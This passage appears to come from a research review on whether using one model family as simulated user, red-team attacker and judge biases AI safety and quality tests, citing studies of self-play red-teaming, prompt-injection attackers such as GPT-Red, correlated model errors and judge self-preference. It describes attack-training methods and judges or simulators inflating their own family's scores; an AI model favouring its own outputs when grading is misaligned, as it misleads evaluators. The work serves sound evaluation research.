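In the cases discussed so far, using one model family for both roles has made the test easier. It could instead make the test harder, and $\gamma$ negative, if a model were especially good at finding weaknesses in models from its own family. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that methods which separate the attacker from the defender are less able to expose weaknesses specific to one model, so its method trains a single model in both roles.

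Research on self-prediction gives the idea some support. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models learned to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did, even though both had trained on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour. The other models tested showed the same advantage.

Researchers dispute the reason. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the original interpretation was that a model has privileged access to its own workings, but a later analysis found only that models predict similar models better, and that each model is most similar to itself. The second explanation matters more for same-family tests because it would extend some of the advantage to related models, while privileged access would help only when the same model plays both roles.

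Even if a simulated user can predict the answers of an assistant from its own model family, it won't necessarily test that assistant harder. A simulated father told to act like an ordinary parent has no reason to search for a question the assistant will answer badly. An adversarial auditor does, especially if it can roll the conversation back and try again. Using the same model family for both roles is therefore more likely to make a test harder when the simulated user is instructed to provoke a failure.

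Even a same-family user set on causing failures can exploit only the weaknesses it tests. In the medicines example, suppose this user found that the assistant handled gradual parents worse than direct ones, and played a gradual parent every time. The measured failure rate would rise from 2.05% to 5%, still below the true 8%, because the user would have missed the oblique moves. Coming from the same family can make a user better at choosing among the moves it considers while also reducing the range of those moves, and $\gamma$ measures only the net result.

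### What self-play training assumes

The most developed case for using one model on both sides comes from safety training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model alternates between attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or innocent request, and the defender responds. A separate classifier grades the exchange. The defender earns rewards for refusing harmful requests and answering innocent ones, and the attacker earns rewards when the defender gets either wrong. As the defender improves, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find new ones.

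Self-play found a wider range of attacks than training an attacker against a fixed defender. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% under self-play. This supports having both sides adapt, but it provides little evidence about the effect of using the same model family for both, since the comparison did not include an adapting attacker from another family.

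Liu and colleagues also argue theoretically that the defender must be safe on every prompt at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a refusal, and more than 0 for a safe, useful reply. If some prompt still produced an unsafe reply at equilibrium, the attacker could send it every time and hold the defender to −1. Since the attacker can't improve on its equilibrium strategy, the defender must already be getting −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so the players would not be at equilibrium.

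The argument assumes that the attacker can send the dangerous prompt every time. A real attacker is a language model, and if it never generates the prompt, it can't learn that sending it is rewarded. In the medicines example, if the attacker can make only direct and gradual moves, training could eliminate both kinds of failure and then stop, because neither player could gain anything more. The model would score 100% against itself. With people, it would still fail on 30% of oblique moves, for a true score of 94%.

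Liu and colleagues acknowledge part of this limit. In an appendix, they restrict the attacker to a permitted set of strategies and say the guarantee then covers attackers within that set. They also say the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training will reach one.

In their results, the defender's rate of harmless replies during training settled near 100% against its own attacks. An outside system that plans attacks over several turns, partly with GPT-4o, still succeeded against the trained models in 62% to 80% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 76% to 88% before training. The outside attacks were longer as well as less closely related to the defender, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to how closely attacker and defender were related. But a high score in self-play was a poor guide to the score with another tester.

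*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of equilibrium, in which the defender must give its best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker would not choose to send. Wen and colleagues point out that Self-RedTeam guarantees safety only on average, which allows an occasional unsafe reply. The stricter definition closes that gap in theory, but the defender still learns only from the prompts it sees in training. Wen and colleagues also say that the exact equilibrium is generally intractable to calculate for language models, and that the attacker's exploration depends heavily on its starting data and ability. Their attacker began with examples of 20 strategies, with reasoning supplied by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the variety in its attacks came from outside its own model family.

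OpenAI's experience also suggests that an attacker may not develop varied attacks unless its training includes variety. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker built from GPT-5.5 and trained mainly to find prompt injections, which are malicious instructions placed in material that an assistant reads. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses produced a wider range of attacks.

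GPT-Red is the best evidence that a model can be a very effective tester of another model from its own family. It found more successful attacks on GPT-5.1 than human testers did in the same scenarios. But much of its advantage seems to have come from training and practice, because GPT-5.5 without that training only roughly matched the humans when it had to produce a single attack. Wallace and colleagues did not train an unrelated model in the same way, which would have shown whether being from the same family helped. They add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

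All of this concerns users who want the assistant to fail. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* why self-play is less reliable when both sides want the same outcome. In a competitive game, an AI that plans for the best opponent can only gain from a human mistake. In one of their examples, its plan would earn 3 points against that opponent but earns 7 when the human errs. In a cooperative game, an AI that plans for a perfect partner tries for 8 points and gets 1 when the human makes the wrong move.

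One study tested this with a cooking game where two players make soup together. AI players trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies and much worse with a model of human play. With real people, AI players trained on human data did better than the self-trained ones in most kitchens, but by less than in simulation. The frightened father's case is closer to this game than to an attack, because he and the assistant both want the boy to be safe. He fails to mention the syrup, and an assistant that has practised only with partners who mention it may never learn to ask.

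Researchers who study cooperative games have a simple partial check for this problem. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) pairs players from separate training runs, on the reasoning that players who can't work with each other are unlikely to work with people. A simulated user from a different model family can serve the same purpose in a safety test. If the assistant's score drops sharply with this user, the tester has a reason to look for moves that the related user left out. Even if the score doesn't drop, both users may be leaving out the same moves.

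## How related models judge, recognise and talk to one another

Simulated users from two different families can leave out the same moves because models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. Researchers have used exam questions and models acting as judges to measure this overlap and how much larger it is between models from the same developer. Neither task is the same as playing a user, and none of these studies measured a change in a safety score.

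### Shared wrong answers

When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong option more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. Pairs of models gave the same answer on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. For 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, the agreement rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

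A shared developer explained only a little of this. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same developer agreed 2.2 percentage points more often in the first set and 6.6 points more often in the second. In the second set, where Kim and colleagues also knew which models had the same base architecture, sharing one added 7.6 points, so a pair with the same developer and architecture would agree about 14 points more often. In the first set, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often, about six times the effect of a shared developer.

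Company names also don't reliably show whether two models are related. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, yet Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A tester who paired these models would record a cross-family test even though the two may be related.

Raw agreement can mislead, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

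$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability that they would do so if their accuracies were unchanged but their mistakes were independent. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.42, or 42% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

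Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its band from other developers. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. If the trend continues, switching to another developer's model will do less to remove shared blind spots as models improve.

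### Does a shared developer add anything?

Later studies disagree about whether models from one family share more errors than unrelated models do. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models on questions about images and found that models from the same family clearly did. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true, using two methods to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. Models from the same family again had more closely related errors.

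*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested six more recent models on picking the better of two answers: three Gemini models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The table gives the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail together.

| Study | Task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
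| *Hidden Clones* | Questions about images | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first method | Rejecting false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second method | Rejecting false claims | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Hossain and colleagues, general data | Picking the better answer | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Hossain and colleagues, safety data | Picking the better answer | 0.32 | 0.60 |

On the safety data, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 shared far more errors with one another than the Gemini models did. This is the opposite of what a family effect would produce, but the shared errors may not reflect shared blind spots. The models disagreed with the reference labels on about a third of these pairs, and some of the labels may be debatable. If so, sensible judges would disagree with the same labels.

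Two studies of smaller models also found little sign of a family effect. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model resembled those of a large Qwen model more closely than a smaller Qwen model's did. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models to estimate quantities and could not distinguish related pairs from unrelated ones. Across four data sets, however, errors correlated more strongly between two runs of the same model (0.73 to 0.91) than between two different models (0.37 to 0.60). Self-play may therefore carry more risk of shared blind spots than pairing two different models from one developer.

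High correlations between models from different developers also need careful interpretation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some events surprise everyone, so well-informed people would also have made many of the same errors.

### Why less correlated models can miss just as much

For a safety test, the important figure is how often both models miss the same thing. Gorbett and colleagues show how this depends on each model's own error rate as well as on the correlation. Suppose two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$. The rate at which both accept the same false claim is

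$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two related models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. If replacing one of them with an equally accurate unrelated model lowers the correlation to 0.26, this shared rate falls to 8.2%. But if the unrelated model accepts 26% of false claims, its lower accuracy cancels the benefit and the shared rate is again 9.8%.

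Measured results were similar for related and unrelated pairs. With the first method, both models in a related pair accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for unrelated pairs. With the second, the rates were 8.4% for related pairs and 8.9% for unrelated pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of family.

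Gorbett and colleagues also looked for shared errors without knowing which claims were true. They paired each claim with its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. But this test misses the mistake if both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because their answers are consistent. Similarly, if a simulated user and an assistant shared a false assumption about medicine doses, their conversation would contain no contradiction to reveal it.

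Some mistakes are common to almost every model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all failed the same 3.3% of questions in one set, about 30 times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs. The rate was still higher than predicted when the study kept only one model per developer. If simulated users have similar shared blind spots, replacing a Claude user with a GPT user will not expose them.

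Adding more judges from other families has limited value for the same reason. Hossain and colleagues estimate the number of independent judges that a panel is worth as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ their average error correlation. On general data, the correlation among the GPT, Claude and Grok judges was 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were worth about 2.2. Adding weaker open-weight models to six frontier judges doubled the number on general data, from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. A tester looking for a different sort of simulated user might therefore gain more from a weaker or differently trained model than from another leading developer's assistant.

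In all of these tests the models answer questions, whereas a simulated user has to think of what to say. A model may know that kitchen spoons vary in size and still never write a father who measures with one. Shared factual errors are therefore only a rough guide to shared omissions.

### Familiar text and favourable judges

Models also tend to favour text from their own family when they act as judges. In the crossed experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges from all four families gave answers from their own family more support than the other judges did. The difference ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

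One possible reason is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. Awuni and colleagues recorded these probabilities for the first 400 characters of every answer. The mean log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%.

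Familiarity, measured by predictability, accounted for much but not all of the link between shared family and support. In a statistical model that controlled for answer quality, style and length, the coefficient for a shared family was 0.299, equivalent to odds of support about 1.35 times as high. When Awuni and colleagues added the difference in predictability between the two answers, the coefficient fell to 0.116, or odds about 1.12 times as high.

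The drop doesn't prove that familiarity causes favouritism. Clear writing, for example, might make an answer both easier to predict and better. Coefficients in this kind of model can also shift for purely mathematical reasons when a variable is added. Awuni and colleagues call the result descriptive and say a direct test would change an answer's predictability while keeping its quality fixed. They did check quality against human judgments on a subset of the answers, and the family coefficient rose only from 0.370 to 0.382.

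Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models similar to themselves, even across developers. They had nine judges grade free-text answers from a range of models and compared the grades with each model's accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher grades than their accuracy warranted. In one case, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41%).

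The preference also varies by family. Using human ratings as the reference, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT and Claude judges favoured other models in their families but that Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but large enough to change the ranking of closely matched models. Both this study and the one by Awuni and colleagues used models that are now old.

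### Difficult questions can look like favouritism

A judge may vote for its own bad answer simply because the question is too hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier studies of self-preference with a check for this. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how often the judge still voted for its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's, also worse than the rival's, and measured how often the judge voted for that one. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

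The correction, which subtracts the chance a model gives to other models' inferior answers, removed most of the apparent bias in many cases. On one set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of winning, and 6.8 percentage points remained after the correction. For Gemma 2 9B, 22.9 of 43.5 points remained, and for Qwen 2.5 7B on a reading test, none did. Only about half of the earlier results were still statistically significant.

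Roytburg and colleagues tested whether models favour their own answers, so their result doesn't directly overturn the family preference that Awuni and colleagues found. Awuni's design also guards against part of the problem, because it compares different judges on the same answers, and a judge that guessed would not keep favouring one family.

But a judge can favour related models because it shares their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer itself, and that it often overrated models from its own company. If a Qwen judge misses an error in a Qwen answer that other judges catch, the result looks like a preference for its own family. In a safety test, this kind of judge would let the kitchen spoon pass, whether or not it liked the assistant's style.

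### Does the judge need to recognise its relatives?

Some researchers have suggested that models favour their own answers because they recognise them. A medical study suggests that hiding which model wrote each answer does little to prevent this favouritism. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 clinicians' questions. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. The figure was 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for the smaller Qwen model.

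Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with the names showing. The average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. A judge may still recognise its own style when the names are hidden, but showing them did not increase the bias. Similar habits may also affect a simulated user, even if nothing in the test tells it which assistant it is talking to.

The study also suggests that the preference extends to related models. On average, judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each judge's verdict on its own answer, but those were only half of the verdicts, because each family had two judges and two answers. If judges had favoured only their own answers, the family average would have been around 0.6. The published averages imply that judges favoured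 their relative's answer by about 1.15 positions, nearly as much as their own. Doctors had not finished checking the answers, so the rankings can't show which judges were right.

By contrast, *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that judges do not always favour related models. The study had four models judge conversations in which an assistant handled a customer's complaint. Each judge rated its own model more generously than the other judges did, by 0.09 to 0.27 standard deviations. But the GPT-5 judge was harsher than the others on GPT-4o mini, an older relative, and showed no clear bias for or against GPT-4o. Being related may matter less when the models differ greatly in age or ability, as they often do when a developer uses an older model to test a new one.

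### Keeping the judge's bias out of the user comparison

Favouritism by judges can affect a safety score directly, and a careless experimenter could mistake it for an effect of the simulated user. Suppose a Claude judge gives every Claude assistant two extra percentage points. In a crossed design with the same judge throughout, the Claude assistant gets those points with both simulated users. The extra points cancel in the formula for the family effect $\gamma$, which depends on how each assistant's score changes from one user to the other.

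The points don't cancel if the judge changes along with the user. If a Claude model is both user and judge in one half of the experiment, and a GPT model is both in the other half, each assistant gets the two extra points only when the user and judge come from its own family. The formula then gives $\gamma = 2$ even if the simulated users make no difference. Anthropic's large audit of Mythos 5.1 used Claude models in every role, so any favouritism by the judge would be part of the Claude scores.

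It is unknown whether familiarity has the same effect on a simulated user, which has to write another message rather than give a mark as a judge does. If the user model can easily predict the assistant's advice, it may be more likely to write a reply that accepts it. The simulated father would then agree to wait, and the conversation would end before he mentioned the syrup. But predictable advice could also let him move on to his next problem, which might expose a failure.

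Testers with access to the user model's probabilities could check this by measuring how predictable each of the assistant's replies is to the user model and whether more predictable replies get less pushback. They would need to reword the same advice in more and less familiar styles to separate the effect of predictability from that of quality.

### Copies in conversation

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes 200 conversations, each 30 turns long, in which copies of Claude talked to each other without a task. The copies almost always began to discuss consciousness, then thanked each other effusively. Most conversations ended with spiritual themes, sometimes in emoji or blank messages. Something similar happened within 50 turns in about 13% of automated behavioural tests, even though those tests gave the models tasks or roles.

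These conversations show how far two models can drift when neither objects, changes the subject or leaves. A simulated user that drifts like this no longer represents a person. But any two agreeable assistants might do something similar, so testing whether the drift happens because the models are related requires repeating the conversations with an unrelated partner.

Telling a model that its partner is a copy can also change how it behaves. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), Long and Teplica had models play a repeated game in which each player decides how much to put into a shared pot. They told the models that their opponent was either another AI or themselves. This changed how much the models cooperated, but whether they cooperated more or less depended on the setting. Implicit cooperation in a safety test is different because it doesn't require telling the model who its partner is.

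The complaint conversations run by Ng and colleagues are closer to a safety test, because one model played the customer and another played the assistant. In one check, they tested seven assistants, once with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the customer and once with GPT-5. Scores from 1 to 5 measured how well the assistant handled the complaint.

| Assistant | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as customer | GPT-5 as customer |
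|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5 | 3.53 | 3.59 |
| GPT-4o | 2.98 | 2.91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.49 | 2.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.23 | 2.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.78 | 3.09 |

For the two models that played both roles, the formula for $\gamma$ gives a self-play advantage of 0.03 points, which is less than repeated runs of the same pairing typically differed. The older GPT models did slightly worse with the GPT-5 customer than with the DeepSeek one, the opposite of a family advantage. The largest changes were in Gemini and Qwen, which are unrelated to either customer. Gemini lost half a point with the GPT-5 customer, and Qwen gained 0.31.

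The customers in this experiment had instructions to reveal their story gradually, which leaves less room for implicit cooperation than an ordinary persona does. When Ng and colleagues gave the assistants the customer's whole story at the start, the assistants scored higher on all three of the study's measures of fair treatment.

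## Experiments that swap the model playing the user

In the complaint experiment by Ng and colleagues, only two of the seven assistants also played the customer. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller test in *Claw-Eval*, where models from three developers each played the user with all three as assistants. This is the most direct published comparison of related and unrelated pairings discussed so far, but it measures the quality of advice, not its safety.

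### Three models from three developers

Claw-Eval sets AI models practical tasks, 38 of which are consultations on subjects such as law, finance and data analysis. The simulated user opens with a vague request and gives more information only when the assistant asks for it. An assistant's success correlated strongly with how well it chose its questions (0.87) and hardly at all with how long the conversation ran (0.07). In the case of the frightened father, the assistant also needed to ask for a missing fact.

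Claude Opus 4.6 normally plays the user in these tasks and grades them. To test whether this favoured Claude assistants, Ye and colleagues repeated all the conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles, and then with GPT-5.4 in both. The figures are the percentages of tasks that each assistant passed on all three attempts, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Assistant | Claude as user and judge | Gemini as user and judge | GPT as user and judge |
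|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4 (26) | 63.2 (24) | 50.0 (19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.8 (25) | 57.9 (22) | 34.2 (13) |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.5 (23) | 55.3 (21) | 47.4 (18) |

Every assistant appears once with every user, so differences in the assistants' strength and the users' difficulty cancel out. The family effect $\gamma$ is then the average of the three same-family scores minus the average of the other six:

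$$\gamma = 57.9 - 54.8 = 3.1$$

Related pairings scored about 3 percentage points higher. The choice of user and judge had a much larger effect. The three assistants averaged 64.9% with Claude in those roles and 43.9% with GPT.

The effect also varied between families. GPT-5.4 passed 47.4% of tasks when paired with itself, 5.0 points more than the 42.4% expected from its average score and the difficulty of the GPT user and judge. The same calculation gives +2.3 points for Gemini and −1.2 for Claude.

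Each of the 38 tasks is worth 2.6 points, so the whole family effect amounts to little more than one task. The effect also depends heavily on a single cell of the table, because Gemini passed only 13 tasks with GPT as user and judge. If Gemini had passed 18, as GPT-5.4 did, $\gamma$ would be 0.9.

Ye and colleagues looked mainly at Claude's lead. Claude came first with each of the three models as user and judge, and its lead was no larger when Claude filled those roles. But the lead was only one task in two of the cases and two tasks in the third. It also depends on the runner-up's score. With GPT as user and judge, the runner-up was GPT-5.4, so a family effect there would have narrowed Claude's lead and made any Claude advantage elsewhere look bigger.

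They also report that the effects of a model's own family "differ in sign". When Gemini replaced Claude as user and judge, the Gemini assistant lost 7.9 points and the other two lost 5.2 each, which looks like a penalty for sharing a family with the user and judge. Gemini's figure is positive (+2.3 points) because it also includes the GPT column, where the Gemini assistant did very badly. Because the sign changes with the choice of comparison, the estimate is weak evidence.

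A more serious problem is that the judge changed along with the user, so favouritism by the judges could explain the whole effect. Ye and colleagues changed both roles because regrading old transcripts can't show how a different user would have behaved. But they could still have had a single judge regrade all nine sets of new conversations, which would have isolated the users' part in $\gamma$.

### A fixed judge and a user that follows rules

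*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) did keep the judge fixed. Its test checks whether an assistant keeps track of a user's requirements as they change. In one scenario, the owner of a bakery with two part-time employees plans a modest partnership with a coffee shop. Over several messages she adds daily deliveries at six in the morning, a staffed counter, catering and subscription boxes, and then asks for a timetable. The assistant passes only if it recognises that the bakery can't do all this.

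On 100 scenarios, Chen and colleagues tried three models as the simulated user. The table shows the percentage of scenarios that each assistant passed.

| Simulated user | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38 | 31 | 34 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 36 | 30 | 33 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34 | 29 | 33 | 44 |

None of the user models came from the Claude family, and the Claude assistant scored almost the same with all three, so the users seem to have been about equally demanding. For the other three assistants, the same-family pairings averaged 33.3% and the cross-family pairings 33.0%, so $\gamma$ is about +0.3 points. None of the same-family pairings is self-play, because in each family a smaller model played the user for a larger one.

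This simulated user's design leaves little room for a family effect. A model first reads the assistant's reply and notes what the assistant did and missed. Fixed rules then determine the user's next move, such as correcting the assistant or supplying a fact, and the model puts that move into words. A related model might read the reply more generously or state a fact more clearly, but it can't decide to mention the cold syrup early. When Claude Opus 4.6 plays the user in Anthropic's tests, it can make that choice unless the brief prevents it.

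Chen and colleagues also showed the user model the whole scenario and let it decide what to reveal and when. Human reviewers found the intended difficulty in only 3 of 40 of these conversations, compared with 35 of 40 when the rules were in place.

In one of the failures, a parent had to choose a children's camp that cost under 500 yuan and didn't clash with a Saturday swimming lesson. The unrestricted user moved the lesson, stretched the budget and chose a camp that should have been unsuitable, so the assistant had no conflict to notice. This implicit cooperation can happen whichever family the user model comes from. The trial used the same user model and assistant throughout, so it does not show whether sharing a model family makes the problem worse.

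User messages recorded with one assistant are not a neutral test of another, because the assistant evidently influences what the user writes. Chen and colleagues also tested replacing the live simulated user with recorded messages, using scenarios that one assistant had passed and another had failed. When the failing assistant received the user messages from the successful conversation, 45.8% of the failures became passes. When the passing assistant received the messages from the failed conversation, 54.2% of the passes became failures. Replaying an assistant's own earlier user messages changed only 3.6% of results.

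### When the simulated user also sets the score

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how assistants handle emotional conversations, shows a much larger effect. It tested 15 assistants on 213 scenarios in which the assistant had to comfort a user, hold a boundary under pressure, repair trust after a mistake, or build rapport with a stranger.

The model playing the user also produces the numbers used for scoring. After each reply, it updates one number for how upset the user is and another for how willing the user is to engage with the assistant. A formula turns the final numbers into a score. On the scale used in the published table, 0 means the user ended where they began, +100 means a realistic good outcome on both measures, and −100 means a complete breakdown.

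Zhu and colleagues ran the whole test with Qwen3-Max as the user and again with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both models were also among the assistants.

| Assistant | Qwen3-Max as user | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 20.6 | 14.8 | +5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4 | 23.3 | −8.9 |
| Three other Qwen models, average | −0.4 | 0.7 | −1.0 |
| Ten models from other developers, average | 17.0 | 18.4 | −1.4 |

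Each model did much better as the assistant when it also played the user. The formula for $\gamma$, applied to the first two rows, gives a self-play advantage of about 7.4 points on this 200-point scale. The Qwen user was only slightly harder than the DeepSeek one for the ten unrelated assistants, so a difference in difficulty doesn't explain the result.

The other three Qwen models got almost no benefit from a Qwen user. Their scores changed by about the same amount as those of the unrelated assistants. Two of the three are much smaller than Qwen3-Max, but even Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, the model most like it, scored 2 points lower with the Qwen user. The advantage therefore seems to come from self-play rather than from sharing a model family. This fits the earlier finding that two runs of one small model share more errors than two different models do.

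Self-play changed the leaderboard a good deal. Qwen3-Max ranked 3rd when it also played the user and 11th when DeepSeek did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked 2nd when it also played the user and 10th when Qwen did. Zhu and colleagues also had people talk to pairs of anonymous assistants in the same scenarios and pick the better one. Based on more than 4,000 of these choices, the two models ranked 8th and 9th. For both models, the simulated user from the other model family gave a rank closer to the human one.

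These results don't show whether the copy behaved more gently as a user or gave more credit to replies in its own style, either of which would raise the score. Having an independent judge grade the finished conversations would help separate the two, although the judge might also be influenced by how satisfied the simulated user sounded.

After Zhu and colleagues removed each simulator's own model, the rankings from the two simulated users had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings. Their correlations with the human ranking were lower, at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.70 for DeepSeek. For example, people ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash first and second, while the Qwen user ranked them fourth and eighth and the DeepSeek user ranked them fifth and tenth. Agreement between two simulated users is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because both can differ from people in the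 same direction.

In the scenes closest to a safety test, the user pressures the assistant to abandon a boundary. All 15 assistants left the Qwen user in a worse state than at the start in these scenes. Qwen3-Max had the best score, −2.4, but Zhu and colleagues set it aside because the model was scoring itself. The leaderboard gives separate scores for these scenes only with the Qwen user, so it can't show how much of that score came from self-play.

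Training against a simulated user can also inflate a model's score. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B in conversations with Qwen3-Max. Its score rose by 25.3 points when Qwen3-Max played the user in testing, but by only 13.1 when DeepSeek did. The trained model beat all 15 assistants on the leaderboard with the Qwen user, but seven of them beat it with the DeepSeek user. A developer that used the same simulated user for training and testing would see only the better result.

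### Why a stable ranking proves little

Some researchers check for bias by changing the model that plays the user and seeing whether the assistants' ranking stays the same. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, did this at PayPal with five assistants that handled shopping and account requests. In the original set-up, GPT-5 was both user and judge. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-5 as judge, and in the third, Gemini played both roles. The figures are the percentages of conversations in which the assistant achieved the user's goal.

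| Assistant | GPT-5 user, GPT-5 judge | GPT-5 user, Gemini judge | Gemini user, Gemini judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 75.8 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, after extra training | 77.3 | 71.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1 | 65.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.7 | 62.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.6 | 53.8 | 64.6 |

The order is the same in all three columns, and Chuang and colleagues conclude that this rules out a circular bias from using one model family throughout. But with the same Gemini judge, GPT-5's lead over Gemini grew from 10.0 points when GPT-5 played the user to 16.0 when Gemini did, which gives a $\gamma$ of about −3.0. Both models did better with the Gemini user, but Gemini gained only 4.8 points and GPT-5 gained 10.8, the reverse of a family advantage. The two assistants were so far apart that an effect of 3 points in either direction could not have changed their order.

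Only the judge changed between the first two columns, so comparing them isolates its effect. With Gemini as the judge, GPT-5's score fell by 10.0 points and Gemini's by 10.3. The Gemini judge graded every model more strictly and showed no sign of favouring its own. It checked conversations against a written description of the expected result, which probably left less room for subjective judgment than grading on tone or helpfulness would.

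The −3.0 is harder to attribute to the user. The model playing the user also simulated the shop's and the payment system's responses and kept track of the account, so when Chuang and colleagues swapped it, they changed all of these at once. The standard persona also gives complete information from the start and interacts efficiently, so the user has few chances to withhold a fact from an assistant of another model family and volunteer it to one of its own.

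In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) ran a larger ranking check at Amazon, with 25 model versions from six developers. The assistants handled retail and airline requests, and a largely automatic process determined whether they had completed each task, for instance by checking whether the right order had changed in a database. The judge's ranking of the assistants correlated with the ranking by completed tasks at 0.94 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and at 0.93 when GPT-5.4 did.

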